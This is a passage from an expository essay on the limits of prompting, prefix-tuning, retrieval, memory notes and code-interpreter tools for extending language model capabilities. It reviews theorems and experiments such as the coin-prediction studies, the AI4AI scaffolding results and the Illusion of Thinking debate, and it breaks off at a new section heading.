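Here P(τ) is how common the task was in training. The overall prediction is an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by P(τ) times how well the task explains the text so far. A prompt changes these weights, but it can't add a task, because a task whose P(τ) is zero has zero weight whatever the prompt contains, just as pass@k stays zero when p is zero.

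Genewein and colleagues then ask when an ideal prompt exists, meaning a prompt that makes the model predict as well as a predictor built for the target task. If the target is a single task that had some probability in training, a long enough prompt achieves this. If the target is a mixture of tasks, or differs substantially from everything in training, there may be no such prompt.

The word "substantially" matters because a predictor trained on coins with biases from across the whole range can handle a bias that never came up in training, treating that coin as another example of a familiar kind. What counts as new is much harder to determine for a large language model, since nobody can list the tasks in its training data. Real networks also only approximate the ideal predictor.

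### One coin and two coins

To test the account, Genewein and colleagues trained small transformers, and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time), on sequences of 100 coin flips. For each sequence they drew a new bias, the chance of heads, at random between 0 and 1. The best predictor for such data follows a rule due to Laplace. After n flips with k heads, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

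(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt for this model is a run of flips placed before the sequence. With one head in eight flips, the rule correctly gives a 2/10 chance of heads, but one more head would raise it to 3/11, or 27%. With 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the rule gives 20.06%, and another head barely changes it. A long prompt can therefore turn the general predictor into a nearly perfect one for this coin.

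The experiment allowed prompts of only six tokens. None of the 64 possible sequences of six flips reached the best performance, as Laplace's rule would suggest, since one head in six gives 25% and no heads give 12.5%. The best performance was reached with a soft prompt, which replaces the network's internal representations of tokens with lists of numbers that an optimiser adjusts to improve the predictions. (Image encoders can also feed a language model numbers in place of token representations.) If a model accepts only text, a scaffold can send it only hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens.

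For the second target, half the sequences came from a coin with a bias of 0.2 and half from one with a bias of 0.8. The best prediction now depends on how likely each coin is to have produced the sequence. After six heads and four tails, the 0.8 coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the chance of another head is about 76%. Laplace's rule gives 7/12, or 58%.

No sequence of flips in the prompt can fix this. The more flips the prompt contains, the more the general predictor's probability concentrates on a single bias, so it can't stay split between 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails only concentrates it on 0.5. Soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short of the best performance, even when lengthened from six vectors to 25. Training all the weights closed the gap. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, also closed it when Genewein and colleagues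 applied it to the transformer.

Both coins were within the range of the training data, but the model lacked the information that only these two would occur. A large language model could perhaps pick this up from one sentence, because its training text includes many discussions of such set-ups, but the coin model cannot take a sentence as input. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt could steer an idealised predictor towards any computable target if its training mixture covered every computable source, although the prompt might have to be extremely long. The limit on prompting therefore depends on how the target relates to the training mixture, and a richer mixture can remove it.

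### What a prefix can change inside the network

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) reach a similar conclusion from the design of the transformer in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They study prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input at every layer. A prefix can do everything a soft or hard prompt can, so its limits also apply to those prompts.

At each position, a transformer divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one, and mixes information from them in those proportions. Suppose that "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to the other words. If a prefix takes half the attention, "salad" gets 30% and the other words 20%, so the ratio between them is still three to two. In general, for a prefix of one vector,

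A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · (1 − aᵢ)

t′ᵢ = aᵢ · v + (1 − aᵢ) · tᵢ

Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j without the prefix, and aᵢ is the share that goes to the prefix when it is added. The output without the prefix is tᵢ, and the vector v depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output in one fixed direction, and the input's content affects only how far the output moves.

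Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer only to sort numbers in ascending order, and it learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. When they fine-tuned its weights on descending order, it learned to attend to the largest numbers first and sorted correctly. When they tuned a prefix instead, it kept attending to the smallest numbers and failed. The small number of trainable values in a prefix doesn't fully explain such failures, because training the same number of values in the weights can be enough to learn a new task. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting can bring out or combine skills from training but may not create skills that need new attention patterns.

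A current chat model sorts in either direction on request, presumably because its training included both. The example therefore shows what may happen when a task is new to a large model, but it is little help in identifying which tasks are new.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. The equations describe one layer that receives the same input with and without the prefix, but in a deep network the prefix changes the first layer's output, so later layers can attend differently. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in large language models, but that performance was still poor. They attribute this to competition for attention, in which a long prefix takes attention away from the input and a short one loses its influence when the input is long.

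Their remedy replaces the prefix, which competes for attention, with a trained matrix elsewhere in the layer. Across six tests with few training examples, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points. But a trained matrix inside the network is more like a weight change than a prompt, so this isn't evidence that better text would have worked. For large models, the claim that prompts can't create skills must now rest more on experiments than on the attention equations.

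### Prompts that can specify any function

Several theorems seem to show that a prompt can add a capability, including a simple one from Petrov and colleagues themselves. Their example has a vocabulary of three tokens and a model that answers one token with another, so there are 3³ = 27 possible ways to assign answers to inputs. A hard prompt of one token can select at most three of these, but a soft prompt of one vector can specify any of the 27. To turn 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1, for example, the vector is (2/3, 1, 1/3). The vector holds all the answers, and the weights of a transformer built for the purpose only look up the entry for whichever token it receives.

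In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang, Chauhan and colleagues extend the idea to continuous functions that don't change too steeply. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and construct a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt selects which one it computes. With a single input, a single output and ten grid values for each, there are already 10¹⁰ functions, so the transformer has to be enormous. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) later showed that much smaller networks suffice, because a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function.

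Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a single transformer and prove that it can compute every computable function, given the right hard prompt for each. The prompt is a program in a very small language, whose instructions move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or stop. The transformer executes this program in its chain of thought. The prompt can't list the answers, because it is finite and the function may have infinitely many inputs. The method is efficient, since a computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of t log t chain-of-thought steps.

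Qiu and colleagues designed the weights to run this language. Each prompt therefore adds a procedure to a network that can already follow procedures, much as Schuurmans's prompts did with Flan-U-PaLM.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, do without any designed or trained weights. They show that a transformer with one attention layer and random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it receives a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the network imitate a standard statistical method that estimates a function from its known values yᵢ at n points xᵢ:

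f̂(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

This formula could estimate a village's temperature from the readings of n weather stations, with nearby stations counting for more. The width h sets how quickly a station's influence falls off with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average, so Hsu and Lai can solve for n prompt vectors, one per known point, that make the random weights produce nearly the same average.

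Accuracy improves with the length of the prompt, but slowly when the input has many variables. For functions with limited steepness, halving the squared error takes roughly three times as many prompt vectors when there is one variable, and about 64 times as many when there are ten.

Genewein and colleagues saw something similar in practice. A soft prompt tuned on sequences of 50 flips brought an untrained transformer close to the best performance on the two-coin task, but the predictions deteriorated quickly beyond that length. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

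### How both sides can be right

The positive and negative results mostly don't conflict, because they are about different transformers. The universality theorems of Qiu and of Wang, Chauhan and their colleagues show that there is a transformer that can compute any function when given the right prompt. The negative results show that, for a given transformer, there is some task that no prompt makes it perform. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove negative results, constructing small sets of examples that a given single-layer transformer can't reproduce, however long the prompt.

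The theorems don't address whether training ever produces a network like the universal ones. Flan-U-PaLM did learn in ordinary training to apply simple rules stated in its prompt, so something like a crude program-follower can arise without anyone designing it. That gives some reason to expect written procedures to work on large models, at least when the steps are simple.

Hsu and Lai's theorem needs a different explanation, because it covers almost every random choice of weights. Petrov and colleagues' limit concerns how a network divides attention among the input tokens, but Hsu and Lai's set-up has only one input token, so there is no division to change. The coin tasks may be easy for a similar reason, since the order of the flips doesn't matter and a network only has to count the heads. Sorting, by contrast, requires comparing the inputs with each other.

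Whoever writes Hsu and Lai's prompt must know the function's values at n points and the exact weights of the network. Everything specific to the function comes from the prompt, and the random network only provides a way of averaging. In this case a prompt does give a network something it never learned, but the network is relaying information from a writer who already had most of the answer.

### What ordinary text cannot do

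Soft prompts can take values that no token has, so theorems about them may not apply to text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a single prompt made of ordinary tokens can make a transformer give the right answer, with high probability, to every query on a list. The paper proves that for some lists, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length may grow as a fixed power of the answer's length.

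The proof relies on the prompt diluting the attention given to the query. If a token in the query gets 1,000 times as much weight as each token in the prompt, it receives half of the attention when the prompt has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% when the prompt has a million. As the prompt grows, the outputs for two different queries become more similar, until the transformer can't give them sufficiently different answers.

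Yu and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, because Qiu's transformer is specially constructed. Its attention goes entirely to the best match, however many other tokens there are. It can also write out its working before answering, whereas Yu and colleagues require the model to answer directly.

When a prompt is very long compared with the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and the same last token. When the prompt is very short, its influence fades as the output gets longer. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the same competition for attention in prefixes. A scaffold can probably limit the fading by dividing a long job into short calls and repeating the instructions in each.

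These theorems describe what happens as lengths grow without limit. They don't give a length at which any particular model will start to ignore the question, so they give no reason to expect a current model to fail on a long manual.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Easy cases may still be common, but an engineer who has tried many prompts without success has only weak evidence that none would work.

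### Examples and written instructions

Worked examples in a prompt may teach the model how to do a task, or only indicate which task to do. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the second possibility in *ELICIT*. They gave models prompts with 16 worked examples and recorded the network's internal activity at the last token. Later they gave the model a new question with no examples and added the recorded activity to one layer. Across 20 tasks and four models, this raised average performance by 11.4% over asking without examples.

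When the stored recordings came only from mathematics tasks, the accuracy of Mistral, an open-weight language model, rose from 2.6% to 21.3% on mathematics. Sixteen examples squeezed into a single vector hardly contain enough mathematics to explain that gain. Most of the ability was presumably in Mistral already, and part of the low starting score may reflect answers in the wrong form. This looks like a hidden capability. (The method also needs access to the inside of the network, so a scaffold that sends only text can't use it.)

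Written instructions can give a model a method it would not have come up with. Many scaffolds keep files of such instructions, often called skills, and load the ones that suit the current task. The model still has to carry out every step. If it performs each step correctly 99% of the time and never notices an error, it completes a 100-step procedure correctly only about 37% of the time. A good instruction file can help by breaking a difficult step into easier ones, but only if the step can be broken into ones the model can do.

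It also matters who writes the file. An expert can include information that was never in the training data, such as how a particular factory handles a fault. A model that writes its own instructions before trying the task can only rearrange what is already in its weights and prompt. That may still help, just as writing out intermediate steps helps. Once the model has seen test results or a user's corrections, it can record something new in its instructions.

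Instructions that work on a few test cases may not work on others. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a prompt's success rate on N sample cases and its success rate in general. For prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

With a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, keeping the gap below ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 890,000 cases. This worst-case guarantee covers every possible prompt, including nonsense strings that happen to fit the sample. A sensible instruction from a person should need far fewer cases. The bound is more relevant to prompts that a program has optimised on a small sample. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt that is long relative to the number of cases can succeed on nearly all of them and fail on nearly everything else.

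Learning a language from a grammar book would combine all of these kinds of learning. The word list consists of facts, the rules for endings and word order are procedures, and applying all the rules at once in a long sentence is a skill. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, an unfamiliar language may be like a coin with an unfamiliar bias if its grammar uses devices found in languages the model knows. A language with a wholly unfamiliar kind of grammar would be more like a substantially new task. A good translation made with the whole book doesn't show that the model learned from the explanations, since it may have relied on example sentences that resemble the test sentences. To find out what the model uses, an experimenter would have to remove the word list, the example sentences and the explanations in turn.

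### Looking things up

A scaffold often can't fit everything that might be relevant into the context window. Retrieval lets it choose. For the question about the pump, a typical system would work like this:

1. In advance, a program splits the manuals into short passages and builds an index. The index may list the words in each passage, or it may hold an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that a small network computes so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
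2. When the question arrives, the program processes it in the same way and scores every passage by how well it matches.
3. The scaffold copies the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model runs on this prompt and writes an answer.

Text placed in the prompt can give a model a fact that did not exist when its training ended. This works so well because the model learned during training how to answer questions from a passage. In the Bayesian account, the passage is new evidence within a task the model has already learned.

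Retrieval contributes little to reasoning. If the manual allows 60 psi below 40°C and 45 psi above, the model still has to combine the rule with the temperature and the reading. The benefit also depends on the search. If it finds the right passage with probability r, and the model answers correctly with probability a when it has the passage and b when it doesn't, the overall accuracy is

ra + (1 − r)b

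Suppose retrieval finds the right passage for 80% of questions (r = 0.8), and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with the passage (a = 0.9) and 10% of the time without it (b = 0.1). Its overall accuracy is then 74%. A better model would raise a, but it would do no better on questions where retrieval failed unless it also knew more of the answers already.

Some questions need several searches in a row. If the question gives only the pump's serial number, one document may link that number to a model name and another may give the limits for that model. The second document doesn't resemble the question, so the system can find it only after reading the first. A scaffold can let the model write a new search after each result, but the model has to work out what is still missing. If each search succeeds 80% of the time and the answer needs three, the system gathers everything only about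 half the time.

A scaffold can retrieve things other than facts. Wang, Yan and colleagues built a system that searches a library of recorded neural network activity for the entries that best fit a question, and does nothing if no entry is similar enough. Combined with BM25, a standard keyword search, the system raised the average score of the small language model Pythia from 22.1% to 28.3%. This kind of retrieval seems to help by selecting an ability the model already has.

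### Notes in place of training

Retrieval can also give a system a memory. At the end of a session, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise it and saves the summary to a file. In a later session, the scaffold retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. The weights stay the same, but the system can recall a user's name, avoid an approach that failed last week or reuse a program that worked. Like Otto's notebook, the file is useful only if the system consults it at the right moment.

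People disagree about how far such notes can replace training. Anyone can read, correct or delete a note, while changing a model's weights may damage unrelated abilities. Genewein and colleagues also cite experiments by Lampinen and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues in which large models generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same kind of information learned through training. For facts and short procedures, notes may therefore be the better choice even when training is possible.

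Notes also have drawbacks that grow with use. The model has to process them again in every session, and they take up space and attention that the current task needs. Genewein and colleagues mention a compromise from work by Bornschein and colleagues, which is to learn from the prompt at first and switch to training the weights once there are enough examples.

The coin experiment suggests a deeper difficulty, which is that a predictor may be unable to represent the pattern in the text it is given. Suppose that on each of 100 days someone flips either the 0.2 coin or the 0.8 coin 50 times, and a scaffold saves all 5,000 results. About half are heads. If the scaffold gives this record to Laplace's rule, the rule predicts heads with a probability of about 50% the next day, even after eight heads in the first ten flips. A network trained on the same record, with each day as a separate sequence,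 would by then assign nearly all its probability to the 0.8 coin. The record contains all the evidence, but Laplace's rule cannot represent "one of two coins, chosen anew each day".

A language model might do better with the same record. It could notice the pattern, write "there are two coins, with biases of about 0.2 and 0.8" in its notes, and use that sentence the next morning. To do so, it must already be able to find such a pattern in data and make predictions from a description of it. If it lacks either ability, a longer record won't help, and someone will have to train the weights or give that part of the work to a program.

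## Can tools do the part of a task that the model cannot?

A scaffold can offload part of a task from the model to a program, such as an interpreter, which runs code that the model writes, or a solver, which takes a problem in a fixed format and returns a solution. These programs do long, exact calculations far more reliably than language models, so offloading can clearly extend what a system does. It is less clear how much the model must still contribute.

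### Dividing the work

Suppose a user asks how hot a certain point on a square metal plate will get. A heater keeps the top edge at 100°C, and ice keeps the other three edges at 0°C. A standard method lays a grid over the plate, here with 31 by 31 points inside the edges, and treats the temperature at each point as the average of its four neighbours. This gives 961 equations in 961 unknowns. With a code interpreter, the work divides as follows:

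1. The model recognises that the question comes down to a system of linear equations.
2. The model writes a short program that numbers the points, builds one equation for each, and puts the 100°C into the equations for the points next to the top edge.
3. The interpreter solves the system. By the usual method of elimination, this takes about 590 million arithmetic operations.
4. The model picks out the number for the point the user asked about and checks that it makes sense.

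The third step is the only one the model cannot do. It is useful only if the other three are right, because a solver returns an exact solution to whatever equations it receives. In the fourth step, the model can check the temperature at the centre of the plate. It must be 25°C, because adding up four such plates, each with a different edge heated, gives a plate at 100°C throughout. But if the model heated the left edge by mistake, the centre would still be at 25°C, even though most of the other temperatures would be wrong.

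### Two arguments that tools add something

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that tools enlarge the set of outputs a model can produce. They were responding to a result by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning can't lead a model to an output that had zero probability before training. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and a verifier rewards the correct ones.

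Since random sampling gives almost every text some tiny probability, Lin and Xu count only outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They then imagine a random function, a black box that assigns to each input a string of m random bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model connected to the box can look the string up. Without the box, the model has to guess it, so for a correct output y that contains the string,

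P(y without the tool) = P(y with the tool) · 2^−m

For m = 20, the factor is 1 in 1,048,576. If the model succeeds half the time with the tool, it succeeds about once in 2.1 million attempts without it, and 10,000 attempts give it only a 0.5% chance of succeeding even once. If the threshold ε lies between the per-attempt success rates with and without the tool, y is within reach only when the model has the tool.

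The proof works because the tool contains the whole answer. By definition, nobody can work out a random function by thinking, so the box resembles a perceiver that reports "the gauge reads 42 psi". The box represents a search engine or a private database fairly well, since these hold facts the model cannot derive, but it represents a Python interpreter poorly, because an interpreter only carries out procedures that a model could in principle write out step by step.

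The theorem also requires that a model with a tool can still do everything it could do without one. Lin and Xu argue that the model can always ignore the tool and write what it would have written without it. This shows that some model with a tool matches the text-only one, but a particular model may behave differently once its prompt mentions a tool.

Lin and Xu's other argument is about length and applies better to interpreters. A program that loops over ten million numbers to check them takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in words takes many millions. They call a strategy feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model can produce an output of at most B tokens that carries it out. They prove that, for any non-trivial kind of algorithm, a model with a tool has more feasible strategies than one without.

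The Tower of Hanoi is a good test. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If writing a move takes ten tokens, a model with a budget of 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). Doubling the budget would make room for the 13-disk solution.

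Any fixed budget is too small to write out some puzzles, though a large enough budget exists for each puzzle. Lin and Xu state their theorem as if one problem size were too large for every budget, but their proof fixes the budget first and then picks the size, and the theorem is true only in that order. It therefore describes a capability that is missing relative to a given budget, and a larger context window or a scaffold that spreads the work over many calls would shift the limit.

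The theorem also applies to strategies for solving a problem rather than to the problem itself. A model that can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time can still find their sum with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

Finally, a program uses few tokens only if its data stay out of the prompt. Lin and Xu give a system of 1,000 equations as an example where the number of tokens doesn't grow with the size of the system, but their count includes the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 measured numbers would take more than a million tokens to type out. The equations for the metal plate avoid this because a simple rule generates them. When there is no such rule, the numbers have to be in a file that the program can open. A long result, such as a list of moves, also has to go somewhere other than the prompt.

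### Measurements with and without an interpreter

To test their claims, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to work with a Python interpreter. They compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B, which had no tool, on two years of AIME, an American school competition, and on 512 especially hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

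| Share of problems solved (%) | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with tool | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH (512 problems) | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. Omni-MATH is more informative. With 256 attempts each, the tool-using model solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve.

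The comparison changes two things at once, because the tool-using model also had extra training. Such training often lowers pass@k at large k, so training alone probably doesn't explain the gains at 256 attempts. Separating the two effects would require testing the trained model with the tool switched off.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, did this with two larger sets of changes to the training. They first showed two Qwen3 models example solutions that used Python, mixed with some that did not, and then applied reinforcement learning. These are the results on BeyondAIME, a set of harder competition problems:

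| Accuracy on BeyondAIME (%) | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after training | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, original | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, after training | 71.0 | 82.5 |

For the 30B model, training added five points with the interpreter off, and turning the interpreter on added another 11.5. Offering the interpreter to the original model lowered its accuracy by eight points, even though the model almost never called it, apparently because the offer alone disturbed its reasoning. Adding a tool can therefore make a model perform worse, contrary to what Lin and Xu assume.

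These results suggest that a scaffold may not be able to supply exact computation to every model. The original Qwen3 models didn't use the interpreter they were given, and the benefit appeared only after a change to the weights. Developers now train many models to use tools, and an interpreter at run time gives those models exact computation that their weights alone do not provide.

The interpreter contributes more than calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits a standard algorithm. The interpreter helped most on the problems that suit one well, but at 256 attempts it still added about nine points on the most abstract problems.

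One of their examples suggests why. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model worked out that, with x = a/(a + b), the sides fit around the circle when

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that searched for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and printed 940. The same answer can be found by hand, because solutions exist only when one number is below six and the other is above six, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The model never found this pattern and didn't need to, because the interpreter replaced part of the insight as well as the arithmetic.

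### When a stronger model writes the program

A weak model doesn't need the ability to choose when to use a tool if a person or another model writes the program beforehand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a Salesforce study, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves them to a box, and the model has to predict where Anna will look for them.

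Qian and colleagues call the model that writes the scaffold the builder. Each builder received 195 questions with their answers, 5% of the total, and instructions for calling the weaker model. It could write any mixture of prompts and code, test the result on the 195 questions and revise it any number of times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 test questions, a set the builder had not seen in full. Judging by the totals, the 195 questions seem to have been among the 3,900, which may have raised the scores slightly. Of the 72 runs, 57 used GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model and 15 used Gemini-3.5-flash.

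All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini improved on its unaided average of 0.488. Their mean was 0.763, and the best, which GPT-5.5 wrote, reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold. The table gives averages over several runs for two of the builders, along with a scaffold that people designed for such questions.

| Accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini (%) | BigToM | Hi-ToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
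|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 50.3 | 56.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| Scaffolds by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 98.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
| Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Scaffold designed by people | 95 | 87 | 98 | 96 | 93.9 |

Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. For example, a program can keep a record of where each person last saw the keys. When someone moves the keys, the program updates only the records of the people in the room. Anna was out of the room, so her record still shows the drawer, and the program answers that she will look there. To answer "Where does Ben think Anna will look?", the program keeps another record of where Ben thinks Anna last saw the keys.

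In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. In another run, which scored 0.879, code answered all of them, so removing GPT-5.4-mini would not have changed any answers. Across the 18 runs with records of which part of the scaffold answered each question, accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of questions that code answered, but only about 0.22 with the amount of code.

Nearly all the scaffolds also included routing, which detects the benchmark a question comes from and sends the question to the matching prompt or program. All 57 scaffolds forced answers into the required format, so there were none without this feature to compare them with. Scaffolds with special handling for negative wording, such as "least likely" instead of "most likely", averaged nine points more than those without it, though their builders may simply have done other things well too. Few scaffolds sampled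 several answers and took a vote. The seven scaffolds that had a model check its answers did worse than average.

BigToM shows how using a shortcut in a benchmark can look like a gain in ability. Its questions depend on whether a character saw something change, and the wording often reveals this, so a program can look for the relevant phrase and apply a fixed rule. In the recorded runs, code answered 94% of the questions on average, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds got every question right.

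The unaided scores on BigToM are also suspicious. Each question has two possible answers, so 50.3% is about what guessing would give. Without a scaffold, Gemini-3.5-flash scored about 49% on BigToM but 98% on MuMA-ToM, which asks about several people's goals and beliefs about each other. A model that can answer those questions should be able to tell whether one character saw a change. The low BigToM scores may therefore have more to do with the format or the answer key's conventions than with a lack of understanding. A builder could learn these from the labelled examples.

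BigToM explains only part of the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds, which also raised the average on the other three benchmarks from 48% to 83%. But BigToM accounts for about three-fifths of what GPT-5.4-mini gained from the scaffolds it wrote for itself, and those scaffolds added almost nothing on MuMA-ToM. So GPT-5.4-mini could find the easy regularities once it had labelled examples and a place to run code, but most of the procedures for the harder benchmarks had to come from a stronger model.

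Qian and colleagues interpret scaffolding mainly as a way to recover ability that the weaker model has but doesn't reliably use. They point out that the gains were largest where the model had scored lowest. But the gain is the new score minus the old one, so some correlation with the old score is bound to appear. Their interpretation also fits poorly with the questions that code answered without the model. For those, the builder put a procedure in the scaffold, much as a programmer would write breadth-first search, and the weaker model had no ability there to recover.

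The same approach could lower a stronger model's score on some tasks. Scaffolds raised Gemini-3.5-flash's average score from 0.761 to 0.871, but 96% of that gain came from BigToM. On Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs, its score fell from 82% to 77%. Rules written in advance can override a model that would have answered correctly. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 answers but also made 105 correct answers wrong.

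The remaining errors were mostly on questions that are hard to turn into rules. For the eight strongest scaffolds together, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 99.9% on questions about where an object really is to 70% on the most deeply nested ones ("Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks it is?"), and it was lower when characters lied. On MMToM-QA, which involves inferring a person's goal from a series of actions, accuracy on the hardest type of question was 68%. Together, the top scaffolds corrected 97% of the original errors, but this measures coverage, and no single scaffold achieved it.

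### The Illusion of Thinking

A well-known argument over what language models can do depended largely on whether they were allowed tools. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks.

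The models had to write out every move, without tools, in at most 64,000 tokens. On each puzzle, accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size, both for ordinary models and for models trained to reason at length. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have limits in exact computation and do not develop general methods for solving problems. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in *Communications of the ACM*, took the results as further evidence that reasoning models fail on problems too unlike their training data.

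Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. According to The Decoder, researchers at Pfizer argued that the models could work out what to do but could not carry out that many steps in text alone. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a small test of this idea, in which several models had to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The Decoder reported that Alex Lawsen wrote the comment as a joke, and the comment calls its test preliminary.

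The Lua result shows that the models know the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. Goedecke points out in a blog post that the algorithm appears repeatedly in training data, and that this explains both why the models know it and why supplying it didn't help. With an interpreter, the system can solve puzzles that the model can't solve in text, because the model recalls the method and the interpreter carries it out.

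Length does not explain all the failures, however. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the seven-disk puzzle, which needs only 127 moves. At move 23 it placed a disk on a smaller one. It wrote 40 more moves and then reported that it had finished. The model had lost track of the disks. Even rare errors of this kind add up over a long procedure, and an interpreter running the same procedure does not make them.

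Checker Jumping is harder for the critics to explain. With three checkers on each side, the shortest solution has (3 + 1)² − 1 = 15 moves, yet two models in the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, solved almost no puzzles of that size or larger. Fifteen moves fit easily within any output limit, so these models apparently could not find a solution. River Crossing is weaker evidence for either side because some of its larger versions have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes.

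A program could still help with Checker Jumping. Three red checkers, three blue ones and an empty space have only 140 possible arrangements, and a standard search would go through them almost instantly. The model would have to state the rules correctly and think of using a search, but it would not have to plan the moves itself.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, reran the puzzles with tools. In one set-up, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. In another, the model wrote code and then worked through it without an interpreter. A third gave the model a scratchpad, so it could write the first 300 moves of a solution, note where the disks were, and continue from there in a new call. With tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, and they made large gains on River Crossing and Blocks World. But both kinds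 of model still failed on some puzzles, so access to an interpreter did not guarantee a working program.

As the scratchpad shows, a tool can supply memory as well as computation. This matters most for state space models, an alternative to the transformer that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that such models, after training on examples of tool use, could search back through their input with a command and solve problems on networks of 1,000 points, much larger than those in training. Here too, the tool became useful after the model had learned to use it.

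The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since Shojaee and colleagues measured what a model can do within a limited amount of text, while the critics were interested in what a system can do with a code interpreter. The Tower of Hanoi results fit both views. The failures on short puzzles are better evidence of a weakness in the models themselves, though all of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

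### Noticing and framing

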